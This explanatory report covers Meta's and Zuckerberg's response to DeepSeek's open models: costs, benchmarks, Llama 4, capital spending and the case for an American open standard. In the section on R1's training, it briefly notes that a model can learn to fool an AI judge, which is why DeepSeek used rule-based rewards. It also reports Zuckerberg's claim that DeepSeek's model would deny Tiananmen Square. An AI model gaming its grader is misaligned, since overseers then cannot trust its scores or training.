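# Mark Zuckerberg's response to DeepSeek and Chinese open-weight competition in 2025

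## What had DeepSeek released, and what had Meta staked on open models?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for AI models that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download for free. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had been giving away its own models, called Llama, since 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped that open models like these would become the industry standard. Over the following months he had to explain what DeepSeek's success meant for that plan. He said, broadly, that Meta would learn from DeepSeek's methods and keep spending heavily on computing, and that the open model the world built on should be American.

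The models in question are large language models, programs that produce text one fragment (a "token") at a time. A model's weights are billions of numbers that store what it learns in training. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages and books. Inference is running the trained model to answer users, and every answer uses computing power. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, works through a problem at length before answering, so it gets more hard questions right but uses more computing power on each.

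A company that sells a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and charges for access, while one that releases an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The training data and code may stay private, which is one reason many specialists avoid calling such models "open source". Zuckerberg still uses the term for Llama, though critics object to it because of the conditions in Llama's licence.

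### DeepSeek's two models

DeepSeek is an arm of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the investor Kevin Xu said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had tried and failed to raise venture capital, so High-Flyer funded it. Xu compared the company to a university laboratory. It had its own data centre and no pressure to make money from its models, so it had little reason to keep its methods secret.

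DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters (another word for weights) in a mixture-of-experts design, which means that only a small part of the network, here 37 billion parameters, works on any one token. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) the company ranked V3 ahead of all other open models and about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The code came under the MIT licence, a short standard licence with very few conditions. The weights came under a licence of DeepSeek's own, as a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*

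R1, the reasoning model, followed on 20 January 2025. Zuckerberg first spoke publicly about DeepSeek on Joe Rogan's podcast on 10 January, between the two releases, so his remarks concern only V3. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pretrained base, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempted mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. This time the MIT licence covered the weights too. DeepSeek (2025) invited users to build commercial products on R1 and to train other models on its outputs, which is known as distillation.

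Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set the new model beside o1. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Subject | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | High-school competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |

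DeepSeek ran the tests on its own models but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China. R1's 0.6-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to a tie, because the test has only thirty questions, and o1 was clearly ahead on the science questions. On 24 January, R1 also shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers.

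Newer models have since surpassed these scores. Even at the time, R1 was not the strongest reasoning model anyone had shown. The analyst Ben Thompson noted in his newsletter, Stratechery, that OpenAI had already demonstrated o3. He thought R1 mattered because it proved that others could reproduce what OpenAI had done, and because people could now run such a model on their own servers for much less money.

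### What the $5.6 million paid for

The best-known number about DeepSeek comes from the V3 report, and it is a simple multiplication. The unit is the GPU hour, one chip working for one hour. The chip was Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, made to satisfy American export limits. Pretraining took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, and V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 2,664,000 hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the last stages, which turned it into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

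(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) × $2 = 2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

Some people did not believe this. Thompson checked the total against V3's size, the amount of training text and the speed of the chips, and found it plausible for what it covers.

The $5.6 million figure covers one successful training run. The report states that it leaves out earlier research and the experiments on design and data that came before the run. It also excludes wages and the price of buying the hardware, since the calculation assumes the hardware was rented. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, guessed that the pretraining experiments alone used two to four times the computing of the reported run, and that running the whole company for a year cost closer to $500 million. His estimates rely on reports that DeepSeek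 had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and he admitted to knowing little about business costs in China. Even if his annual figure is several times too high, the company would still have cost far more than $5.6 million to run.

It is fairer to compare the final training runs. Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, took 30.84 million GPU hours on roughly the same amount of text, which Willison put at eleven times V3's total. At the same $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, also a ratio of eleven, so the mixture-of-experts design probably explains much of the gap. DeepSeek had therefore trained a model that tested better than Meta's with around a tenth of the computing. Comparing the $5.6 million with the $39 billion that Meta spent on capital expenditure in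 2024 would give a ratio in the thousands that means very little.

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper with what CTV News described as the company's first estimate. The paper lists 147,000 H800 GPU hours: 101,000 for an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero, 5,000 for preparing training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 an hour, the total is $294,000. Because R1 starts from V3's pretrained weights, this is in addition to the base model's cost, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained. Together they cost about $5.9 million, again excluding the preparatory experiments.

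Investors did not react until Monday 27 January 2025, when V3's costs had been public for a month and R1 for a week. *Meta gains after Zuckerberg predicts 'really big year' in AI* (Griffin, 2025) reports that American and European technology shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value that day. Nvidia alone lost close to $600 billion, which Nusca (2025), writing in Fortune, called the largest one-day loss of value for any company in American history. Shareholders reasoned that if good models needed so little computing, the world might need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

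### Llama before DeepSeek

Meta arrived at open release partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, but within weeks someone had leaked the weights. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the demand that followed surprised Meta's leaders. Some executives worried that Meta could never charge for something people were used to getting free, or that it would face legal trouble if a hacker used the model. Zuckerberg heard both sides and chose open release. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, free for research and commercial use, with a restriction on companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

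A year later Meta released Llama 3.1 with an open letter from Zuckerberg, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Most of the reasons he gave for Meta's own choice were commercial. Apple and Google control the phones Meta's apps run on, and Meta has often had to accept their rules. Zuckerberg did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way.

Meta could have done that with a private model of its own. By publishing Llama, it also expected outside developers to improve the model, write tools for it and make it cheaper to run, all of which would benefit Meta's own products. This would work only if developers settled on Llama rather than another model. Zuckerberg was confident that they would. He told investors that month that Llama 3.1 could be the point when open models began to become the industry standard, as the free operating system Linux had. In the letter, he predicted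 that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

Meta could afford to do this because the vast majority of its sales, which came to $48.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024, come from advertising rather than from selling access to models. A free model that matches a paid one takes customers from OpenAI without hurting Meta, as Zuckerberg himself explained in the letter. Patrick Wendell of Databricks, a data company that offers Llama to its own customers, told Goldman that Zuckerberg was turning the model into a commodity so that one or two companies could not control all access to AI. According to the news agency AFP's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), published in The Star, doubters said Meta had come late and wanted to disrupt a field that others were winning. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a company that is behind and earns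 its money elsewhere has good reason to make its rivals' product free. Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, still found the policy "hard to justify" on economic grounds alone.

The letter also addressed critics who wanted American companies to keep their models closed so that China could not have them. Zuckerberg replied that this would fail, because America's adversaries are good at espionage and a model's weights fit on a thumb drive. He argued that closed models would probably leave a few big companies and hostile governments with the best models while startups and universities went without. He preferred an open ecosystem in which American firms worked with their government and its allies to stay ahead. He did not discuss what would happen if Americans began to download Chinese models.

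In November 2024, Meta's open-model strategy seemed to be working. Developers had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, and Lambert told Goldman that over 90% of the open models then in use were based on Llama. DeepSeek released V3 five weeks later.

DeepSeek's open model matched o1 in mathematics, which supported Zuckerberg's argument that open models would catch up with closed ones. Meta, like everyone else, could also read DeepSeek's papers and use its weights. Thompson called Meta "the biggest winner of all" because cheaper inference would reduce the cost of putting AI into all its products, and Wall Street took a similar view.

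The model was not Llama, which was a problem for Meta. Lambert judged from V3 alone that DeepSeek had replaced Meta as the leading open-weight laboratory. When R1 followed, Meta had no reasoning model to compete with it, and Llama 4 was still in training. Some of the letter's reasoning still held. Meta still had its advertising income, and it was now even less likely to end up dependent on a closed supplier. But outside developers contribute improvements and tools to the model they choose to build on, and that might now be DeepSeek's. Zuckerberg's case in Washington was also weaker. He had argued that building the world's new products on an American model was the key to staying ahead of China, and The Japan Times carried a report that DeepSeek was "pressure-testing" that strategy.

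It is harder to tell how far developers moved from Llama to DeepSeek than which model scored better. By September 2025 R1 was the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, with 10.9 million downloads. Llama's total of 600 million is far larger, but it covers a whole family of models over almost two years. DeepSeek itself also used Llama. Alongside R1 it released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, two built on Llama and four on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

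## What did Meta's "war rooms" study, and what came of it?

On Sunday 26 January 2025, six days after DeepSeek released R1, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta had set up four groups of engineers, or "war rooms", to study DeepSeek's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) summarised the story the next day in *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers*. Two of the groups were to work out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, so that Meta could do the same with Llama. A third would try to find out what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth would consider how to restructure Llama using DeepSeek's models as a guide. Running costs mattered as well as the $5.6 million training figure. The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup Deepseek rattles US tech sector* reported that OpenAI charged 17 to 27 times as much as DeepSeek for access to comparable models.

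The Information also reported that Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform even the next Llama. That warning is second-hand, since the reporters relied on two unnamed Meta employees, only one of whom described the two cost groups. An anonymous post on Blind, a site where people discuss their employers, had already described panic in Meta's AI division and attributed it to V3, which had outperformed the unfinished Llama 4 on benchmarks.

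Meta confirmed much less on the record. Its spokesman, Jon Carvill, told The Information that the company regularly evaluates all competing models and had done so since it formed its generative AI group. So Meta was certainly examining DeepSeek's work, but the accounts of the four groups and the alarm come from unnamed employees.

Zuckerberg may well have asked for the groups himself, but no published evidence shows it. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that "Mark Zuckerberg's Meta" had assembled them. Tangermann's headline in Futurism changed this to *Zuckerberg Convening Huge "War Rooms"*, though the photo caption below it again credits the company.

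At a staff meeting on 30 January, Zuckerberg described roughly the same job that The Information had, but more calmly. He said that DeepSeek had published its advances, so Meta could read about them and implement them, according to a recording that Business Insider reviewed.

The New York Times (2025) reported on 29 January that some Meta engineers felt vindicated. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, gave a possible reason in a LinkedIn post quoted in Capacity Media's *Meta's AI chief*. He wrote that people who thought China was overtaking America should instead conclude that "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." He said DeepSeek had benefited from Meta's open work, including Llama and PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks. "Surpassing" was too strong, since DeepSeek's model had at best matched o1, and LeCun did not address the fact that the model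 was not Meta's.

### What there was to learn

Meta's engineers had plenty to read. The biggest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that handles every token. A component called the router scores the 256 and sends each token to the best eight. Engineers call a model without this division, such as Llama 3.1 405B, "dense". Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so the comparison is:

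Llama 3.1 405B: 2 × 405 billion = 810 billion operations per token

V3: 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion operations per token

V3 has no such advantage in memory. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so all 671 billion parameters have to be loaded. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, against 405 for Llama. The design suits a company that serves many users from large data centres, as Meta does, but not someone with a single graphics card.

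Google had published work on the idea years earlier. A router tends to send most of the work to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. To counter this, DeepSeek added a small adjustment to each expert's score, which falls when that expert has too much work and rises when it has too little.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory a model needs during a conversation. To produce each new token, a model looks up stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and this store becomes very large for long texts. DeepSeek compresses it with "multi-head latent attention", which Stratechery considered an even bigger breakthrough than the company's work on experts. Based on the models' published dimensions, Llama 3.1 405B stores about 516 kilobytes per token and DeepSeek's V3 stores about 70.

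DeepSeek also saved computing power by doing most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where Meta had used 16-bit numbers for Llama 3.1. Shorter numbers take up less memory and chips multiply them faster, but rounding errors can build up and spoil a long run, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

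R1 added training on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward the model, because a model can learn to fool an AI judge. R1-Zero, which learned without worked examples, improved from 15.6% to more than 70% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test.

DeepSeek had described all of these methods in its papers, but it had not published its training data. That may be why Meta reportedly assigned one group solely to data. An engineer can read how the router works, but has to guess at the data from scattered remarks in the papers and from how the model behaves. TechCentral noted that Meta does not disclose its own training data either.

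### Llama 4

The Information reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice before its release, partly because it did worse than the company had hoped on reasoning and mathematics, which were R1's strengths. Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth. All three use mixture of experts, which no earlier Llama had done, and Meta trained them on images as well as text from the start.

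| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 17 | 15.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 17 | 4.3% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | about 2,000 | 288 | about 14% |

The weekend release surprised researchers, who had expected it at LlamaCon, Meta's developer conference later that month. Companies that host models for others were not ready. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, but the services offering Llama 4 stopped at 128,000 or 328,000, according to *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble*. By June, Fortune (2025) was calling Llama 4 a flop. The complaints it listed included a rushed release, possibly inflated scores and signs that Meta was not keeping up with DeepSeek.

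The complaint about scores mostly concerned Chatbot Arena, where Meta advertised second place for Maverick. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which nobody could download, and the released version later ranked 35th. Platformer's *Meta's Llama drama* described Meta as "seemingly caught gaming a key benchmark". Meta also had to deny training the models on test questions.

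In late April, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that ranked near the top. He took this as a reason to distrust such rankings. He said that trying too hard to do well on them had led Meta astray, and that its real benchmark was how much people valued its Meta AI assistant. Patel objected that this could not be compared across companies, and Zuckerberg replied only that Meta might be able to run other firms' models and find out.

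Zuckerberg argued that Llama 4 was "basically in the same ballpark" as DeepSeek on text with a smaller model, which made it cheaper for the same quality, and that it also handled images. Llama 4 Maverick does have fewer parameters than V3 in total, and it uses less than half as many per token. V3 and R1 handle only text, though DeepSeek had released smaller image models separately. But his comparison applies only to V3, which came out the previous December. Zuckerberg conceded that he could not yet compare Llama with R1 because Meta had not released its own reasoning model.

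Zuckerberg said a Llama 4 reasoning model would come "at some point". He was in no great hurry, because he thought people using a consumer assistant would prefer a generally good answer in half a second to waiting half a minute. That is a sensible choice for WhatsApp, but it left Meta without a competitor to the DeepSeek model that had caused the alarm in January. Meta never released a Llama 4 reasoning model.

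Meta did not release Behemoth either. Zuckerberg had called it Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier". Meta planned to release it in April, then postponed it to June and again to the autumn or later, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. Engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and some staff doubted it would live up to Meta's earlier claims, as SiliconANGLE (2025) also reported.

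### Did copying DeepSeek cause the disappointment?

Nobody has published what the four groups concluded, so it is hard to trace any feature of Llama 4 to them. The closest link is in CNBC's July 2025 article *Meta's AI spending spree is Wall Street's focus in second-quarter earnings*, which reported that R1 had caught Meta off guard and led it to reconsider Llama's design. Some staff wanted Llama 4 to stay dense, partly because Meta had planned to build better voice features on a dense model. Executives chose mixture of experts, partly because of DeepSeek's innovations and partly because they hoped to overtake OpenAI. Llama 4 disappointed developers who had wanted a better Llama 3, and it was not much ahead of the open Chinese models. CNBC's account, again, came from unnamed people.

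In *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, Siegler quoted the report at length and took it as proof that Meta's openness had backfired, arguing that R1 was "largely distilled from Llama". The distillation went the other way, from R1 to two small Llama-based models.

The timing also raises a doubt about CNBC's account. Llama 4 came out 75 days after R1 and 100 days after V3. Meta had enough chips to pretrain models of this size in either period, but on 29 January Zuckerberg told investors that a small Llama 4 model had already finished pretraining. Unless Meta set that model aside, it had settled at least part of Llama 4's design before the war rooms could have learned much.

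Dylan Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Meta Superintelligence*, believed that Behemoth's training had failed for several reasons, among them how it assigned tokens to experts. In V3, each token gets a fixed number of experts, so some experts may end up busier than others. Meta began with the reverse, giving each expert a fixed number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, 100 experts and an average of two experts per token, every expert takes 2 × 1,000 ÷ 100 = 20 tokens. This divides the work evenly, but one token may get five experts and another none. It also works badly when the model answers users, because the model then produces one token at a time and the experts have few to choose from. Partway through training, Meta switched to the usual method of giving each token a fixed number of experts, which the analysts thought left Behemoth worse than if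 it had used that method throughout.

Patel and colleagues also criticised how Behemoth handled long texts. Meta saved memory by cutting the text into blocks, and in most layers the first token of a block has no access to anything before it. This made Behemoth a poor foundation for a reasoning model, which writes long chains of steps that run past the end of a block. Meta lacked the tests to notice this, they wrote. It also switched during training to web pages it had collected itself, which it struggled to clean. No one had the authority to choose between competing research plans. Some of these problems carried over to Scout and Maverick, because Meta had trained them partly on Behemoth's outputs.

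If this is right, the trouble came largely from what Meta did differently from DeepSeek. But the analysts were judging from outside and explaining Behemoth's failure more than the reception of the two smaller models.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has given the fullest explanation of Llama 4's shortcomings under his own name. Gairola (2026), in *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'*, reported his view that the model lacked a clear focus and did not excel at anything. In July 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that Meta had put every idea it had into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". Unlike other laboratories, Meta no longer had people exploring new approaches, so it started Llama 4 behind on both reasoning and mixture of experts.

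Bosworth has an interest in saying that the old team ran out of ideas and the new one has plenty, but his account fits the rest of the evidence better than the theory that DeepSeek's design caused Meta's problems. V3 and R1 had succeeded with that design. Meta adopted it late, and CNBC's sources may be describing how insiders experienced the rush to catch up.

Meta probably lost some goodwill among outside developers by using mixture of experts, which saved computing power in its data centres but did little for people who ran Llama on their own machines. Zuckerberg told Patel that the most popular Llama 3 model was the one with 8 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that model needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, while Scout, the smallest Llama 4 model, needs 109. Zuckerberg promised a "Little Llama" with 8 billion parameters within a few months, but it never appeared.

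On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He made Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, its first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). Zuckerberg later told an interviewer that he had not felt Meta was on course to reach the frontier, so he had decided to "take a step back and build a new lab" (excerpted in Sources, *I saw Meta's new AI lab*).

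## Did DeepSeek support Zuckerberg's case for heavy capital spending?

Zuckerberg set Meta's 2025 budget before DeepSeek frightened investors. In a Facebook post on Friday 24 January, he announced that Meta would put $60 billion to $65 billion into capital expenditure (capex) that year, up from $39.2 billion in 2024. Capex is spending on lasting assets, which for Meta are mainly servers, data centres and networks. Zuckerberg planned to end the year with more than 1.3 million GPUs and to build a data centre large enough to cover a significant part of Manhattan (Fortune, 2025). "We have the capital to continue investing in the years ahead," he wrote in the post (quoted in NBC Washington, 2025).

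Zuckerberg already knew about V3 when he announced the spending figure, and R1 had been out for four days. But companies usually plan budgets of this size months ahead, so DeepSeek was unlikely to be the reason for it. Technology shares fell the following Monday. Two days later, Meta repeated the figure on its quarterly call with investors, where Zuckerberg had to explain why DeepSeek was not a reason to cut it.

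### Zuckerberg's answer to investors

Douglas Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked how faster and cheaper training by DeepSeek and others might affect the amount Meta would have to invest over several years. In the transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg began his reply with a debate that predated R1, about how much of AI companies' computing would go to pretraining and how much to inference. He thought it was already likely that pretraining would not take the largest share. If so, DeepSeek's cheap training run concerned a part of AI spending that was becoming less important.

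Zuckerberg added that moving computing from pretraining to inference "doesn't mean that you need less compute", because a reasoning model can use extra computing to give better answers. Someone has to pay for that extra computing each time the model is used. Meta had made an operating profit of $23.4 billion in the previous three months and could pay for it from advertising, but a company without such a business might not be able to keep paying.

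Finally, Zuckerberg said of Meta's users that "it's going to be expensive for us to serve all of these people," however cheaply the company trained a model. Pretraining a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, but inference costs grow with use. More than 3.3 billion people used Meta's apps every day, and the company was building AI into their feeds and advertisements as well as its assistant.

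Zuckerberg hedged his case for heavy spending, saying it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion" on what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure spending and that he was not sure of the net effect of so many trends at once. He still thought that investing very heavily would be a strategic advantage, but added, "It's possible that we'll learn otherwise at some point." He said he "would bet" on the infrastructure, which is a claim only that DeepSeek had not overturned the case for spending. He did tell another analyst on the call that the news had strengthened Meta's conviction, but he was talking about an American open standard. Fortune's headline that evening, "no reason to rethink spending", was firmer than his words, although the article did report that he thought it too early to judge.

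### When does cheaper AI cost more?

The argument depends on how much people use AI once it becomes cheaper. A company's spending on answers is a product of three numbers:

number of answers × tokens per answer × cost per token

The figures in this table are invented. They show what happens to the cost of 1,000 answers when the cost per token falls tenfold.

| | Tokens per answer | Cost per million tokens | Cost of 1,000 answers |
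|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 500 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| After, with answers 20 times as long | 10,000 | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| After, with answers 5 times as long | 2,500 | $0.20 | $0.50 |

If the cost per token falls tenfold but answers become twenty times longer, as they might when a model reasons at length, Meta spends twice as much on each answer. If they become only five times longer, it spends half as much on each, and its total bill rises only if people also ask for more than twice as many answers. Total spending rises when the growth in the number of answers, multiplied by the growth in their length, exceeds the fall in cost per token. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

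Zuckerberg gave investors one reason to expect very long answers. When Ross Sandler of Barclays asked about agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, Zuckerberg said people would be able to hand over a job such as writing an app and let the system use as much computing as they wanted. In his April interview with Dwarkesh Patel, though, he expected people using a consumer assistant to prefer quick answers. If he was right, the growth at Meta would have to come mainly from the number of answers.

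Zuckerberg was right that a popular assistant can soon require more computation to run than to train, as a rough estimate shows. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text, so pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took as much computation as generating 44 trillion. Meta said in January 2025 that Meta AI had more than 700 million monthly users. If each received 30 answers a month of 500 tokens each, Meta AI would generate 10.5 trillion tokens a month and match V3's pretraining computation in a little over four months.

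But V3's pretraining cost only about $5.3 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. On the same basis, a year of those answers would cost about $15 million. Inference uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the true cost might be ten times that, or $150 million, which is a quarter of one per cent of Meta's $60 billion budget. Answers twenty times as long would raise it to $3 billion, or 5%. Short chat answers from a model as cheap to run as V3 are therefore far from enough to justify the budget. Meta would need much longer answers, far more of them, or other uses for its chips.

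Investors who doubted the budget could point to DeepSeek. It had come close to the best American models with far less computing than Meta owned, so perhaps extra computing did not give a company much of a lead. Overbuilding is also hard to undo. Meta expected to use its servers for about five and a half years, and would have to bear their cost for that long even if demand was lower than expected. Higher demand would not necessarily justify the spending either, since people use Meta AI for free. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta AI would not contribute much to the business in 2025.

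### What the money was for

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, better explained the budget's size. She said most of the 2025 capital spending would go to the core business, meaning the apps and the advertising that pays for them. That business needs ordinary servers to store and deliver photos and videos, as well as what Meta calls "core AI", the systems that choose which posts and advertisements each person sees.

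Core AI was already making money. In the second half of 2024 Meta introduced Andromeda, a system developed with Nvidia that narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand candidates for each viewer. Li said it had improved the quality of the ads people saw by 8% on the objectives Meta tested. DeepSeek's results had little bearing on this kind of work and mattered more to the smaller part of the budget that went to generative AI, such as Llama and the assistant.

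This helps explain why investors saw Meta as more insulated from DeepSeek than Nvidia was. Nvidia sells the chips that cheaper training might make unnecessary, while Meta buys them and could put spare ones to other uses. Li cautioned that the split in her figures between the core business and generative AI was hard to measure, because Meta could move servers it had bought for generative AI to core AI.

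Li, like Zuckerberg, was cautious about the longer term, saying it was "really too early" to know how much capital the business would eventually need. That depended on how efficient models became, how many people used Meta's AI products, how much better the next chips were, and how much money all of it brought in.

### Export controls and electricity

In their April interview, Patel told Zuckerberg that DeepSeek was arguably competitive with Llama despite having less computing power than Meta. He asked how worried Zuckerberg was that China might win if it was also better at building power plants and data centres.

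Zuckerberg answered that China was bringing more power online, and that America would be at "a significant disadvantage" unless it made data centres and power plants easier to build. He also thought that American export controls on chips were "clearly working in a way". DeepSeek's engineers had done impressive low-level work to get more out of their hardware, but he said they had to, because Nvidia could sell them only weakened chips. He thought this work had left the team less time for images and voice, which was why DeepSeek's models handled only text. He did not say whether chips or electricity mattered more.

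This was also an argument for capital spending, because if a shortage of chips takes up engineers' time, a company with plenty of chips can have its engineers work on products instead. This plausibly describes DeepSeek's position, and the slower links between H800 chips gave its engineers a problem that Meta's engineers did not have.

The same facts also support a reading less favorable to Zuckerberg's case, in which the chip shortage led DeepSeek to work more efficiently. Meta would have benefited from V3's roughly tenfold saving in training too, however many chips it owned. Not all of the methods were a response to export controls, since mixture of experts, which saved the most, was an older idea. Zuckerberg's claim that none of the American laboratories had done such low-level work is hard to check because most of them do not publish their methods. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek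 but still had no reasoning model to compete with R1.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg was still arguing that infrastructure was harder to build in America than in countries such as China, according to a Reuters report that the Chinese news site Phoenix relayed in *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026). By then local opposition to data centres had become an election issue in America, and he announced a $1 billion fund to support affected communities.

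### What Meta spent

Meta's capital spending in 2025 was $72.2 billion, 84% more than in 2024 and more than it had planned in January. It raised its forecast range in April, and Fortune reported that part of the increase reflected higher hardware prices, which Li linked to suppliers' costs amid the new American tariffs. In October Meta (2025) raised the range again, from $66–72 billion to $70–72 billion, and said that its computing needs had grown since the previous quarter.

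Meta planned to spend much more in 2026. In January it forecast $115–135 billion (Meta, 2026), which it raised to $125–145 billion with its first-quarter results (S&P Global, 2026). It then raised the lower end to $130 billion in July (Meta, 2026) and to $135 billion in October (Gerut, 2026). To reach even the lower end, Meta would have to spend about $49 billion in the last three months of the year, more than it spent in all of 2024.

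The table shows this spending alongside Meta's revenue and free cash flow, which is the cash from operations minus capex. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Revenue | Capex | Capex as share of revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 164.5 | 39.2 | 24% | 52.1 |
| 2025 | 201.0 | 72.2 | 36% | 43.6 |
| January–September 2026 | 181.7 | 85.8 | 47% | 11.1 |

Investors had mixed feelings about Meta's heavy spending. When its shares slid in October 2025 over the prospect of higher costs, Debra Aho Williamson of the research firm Sonata Insights told KPRC (2025) that revenue growth of 26% showed that AI was working in Meta's advertising. A year later revenue was again growing by 26%, but free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was minus $2.1 billion, and Meta would not yet give a figure for 2027 capex. Its shares rose by more than 5% on the evening of the results,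 then ended the next day down 7%. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, took the fall as a sign of growing doubt about data-centre spending, though there was other bad news that week, including a judge's order that Meta pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal.

Meta kept to its strategy and increased its capital spending, but the increase does not show that Zuckerberg was right about inference. Meta would also have spent more if it had simply been trying to catch up after Llama 4's poor reception, or if it had feared falling behind rivals that were building just as fast. Some of the increase covered higher prices, and the totals do not separate training from inference or the assistant from advertising. Testing his argument properly would require knowing how many tokens Meta generates, what they cost, and how much revenue they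 bring in.

Meta's accounts provide more evidence about his claim that its profits could pay for the spending. They did in 2025, when Meta had $43.6 billion left after capital expenditure. By the autumn of 2026 that surplus had gone, and Meta could no longer pay for its data centres entirely from its earnings. Its long-term debt had grown from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $83.7 billion in June 2026, and in October it was creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. It was in no immediate difficulty, with more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

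## Why did Zuckerberg want an American open standard, and what became of it?

On episode *#2255* of the Joe Rogan Experience, released on 10 January 2025, Zuckerberg complained that the American government made life harder for American technology companies. He said that China was "running at it super hard" in AI and that the United States should want its own companies and "the American standard" to win. If everyone was going to use one open model, he argued, it should be American. He cited DeepSeek, which had released V3 two weeks earlier, as an example of the competition. He praised the company's work and called the model "very advanced", but said it would not give a negative opinion of Xi Jinping and "will deny" that Tiananmen Square happened if asked.

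Zuckerberg gave investors a more commercial version on 29 January, when Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how open source might lower Meta's costs. In the transcript published by Meta, he compared Llama with Open Compute, the project through which Meta shares its designs for data-centre hardware. Meta had not been the first to build such systems, so it had little to gain from secrecy. Once other companies adopted the designs, suppliers standardised on them and prices fell. He expected chip makers and developer platforms to do the same for Llama as more people used it. He then raised DeepSeek unprompted, saying that there was "going to be an open source standard globally" and that it should be American for the sake of national advantage. He added that the recent news had "only strengthened our conviction".

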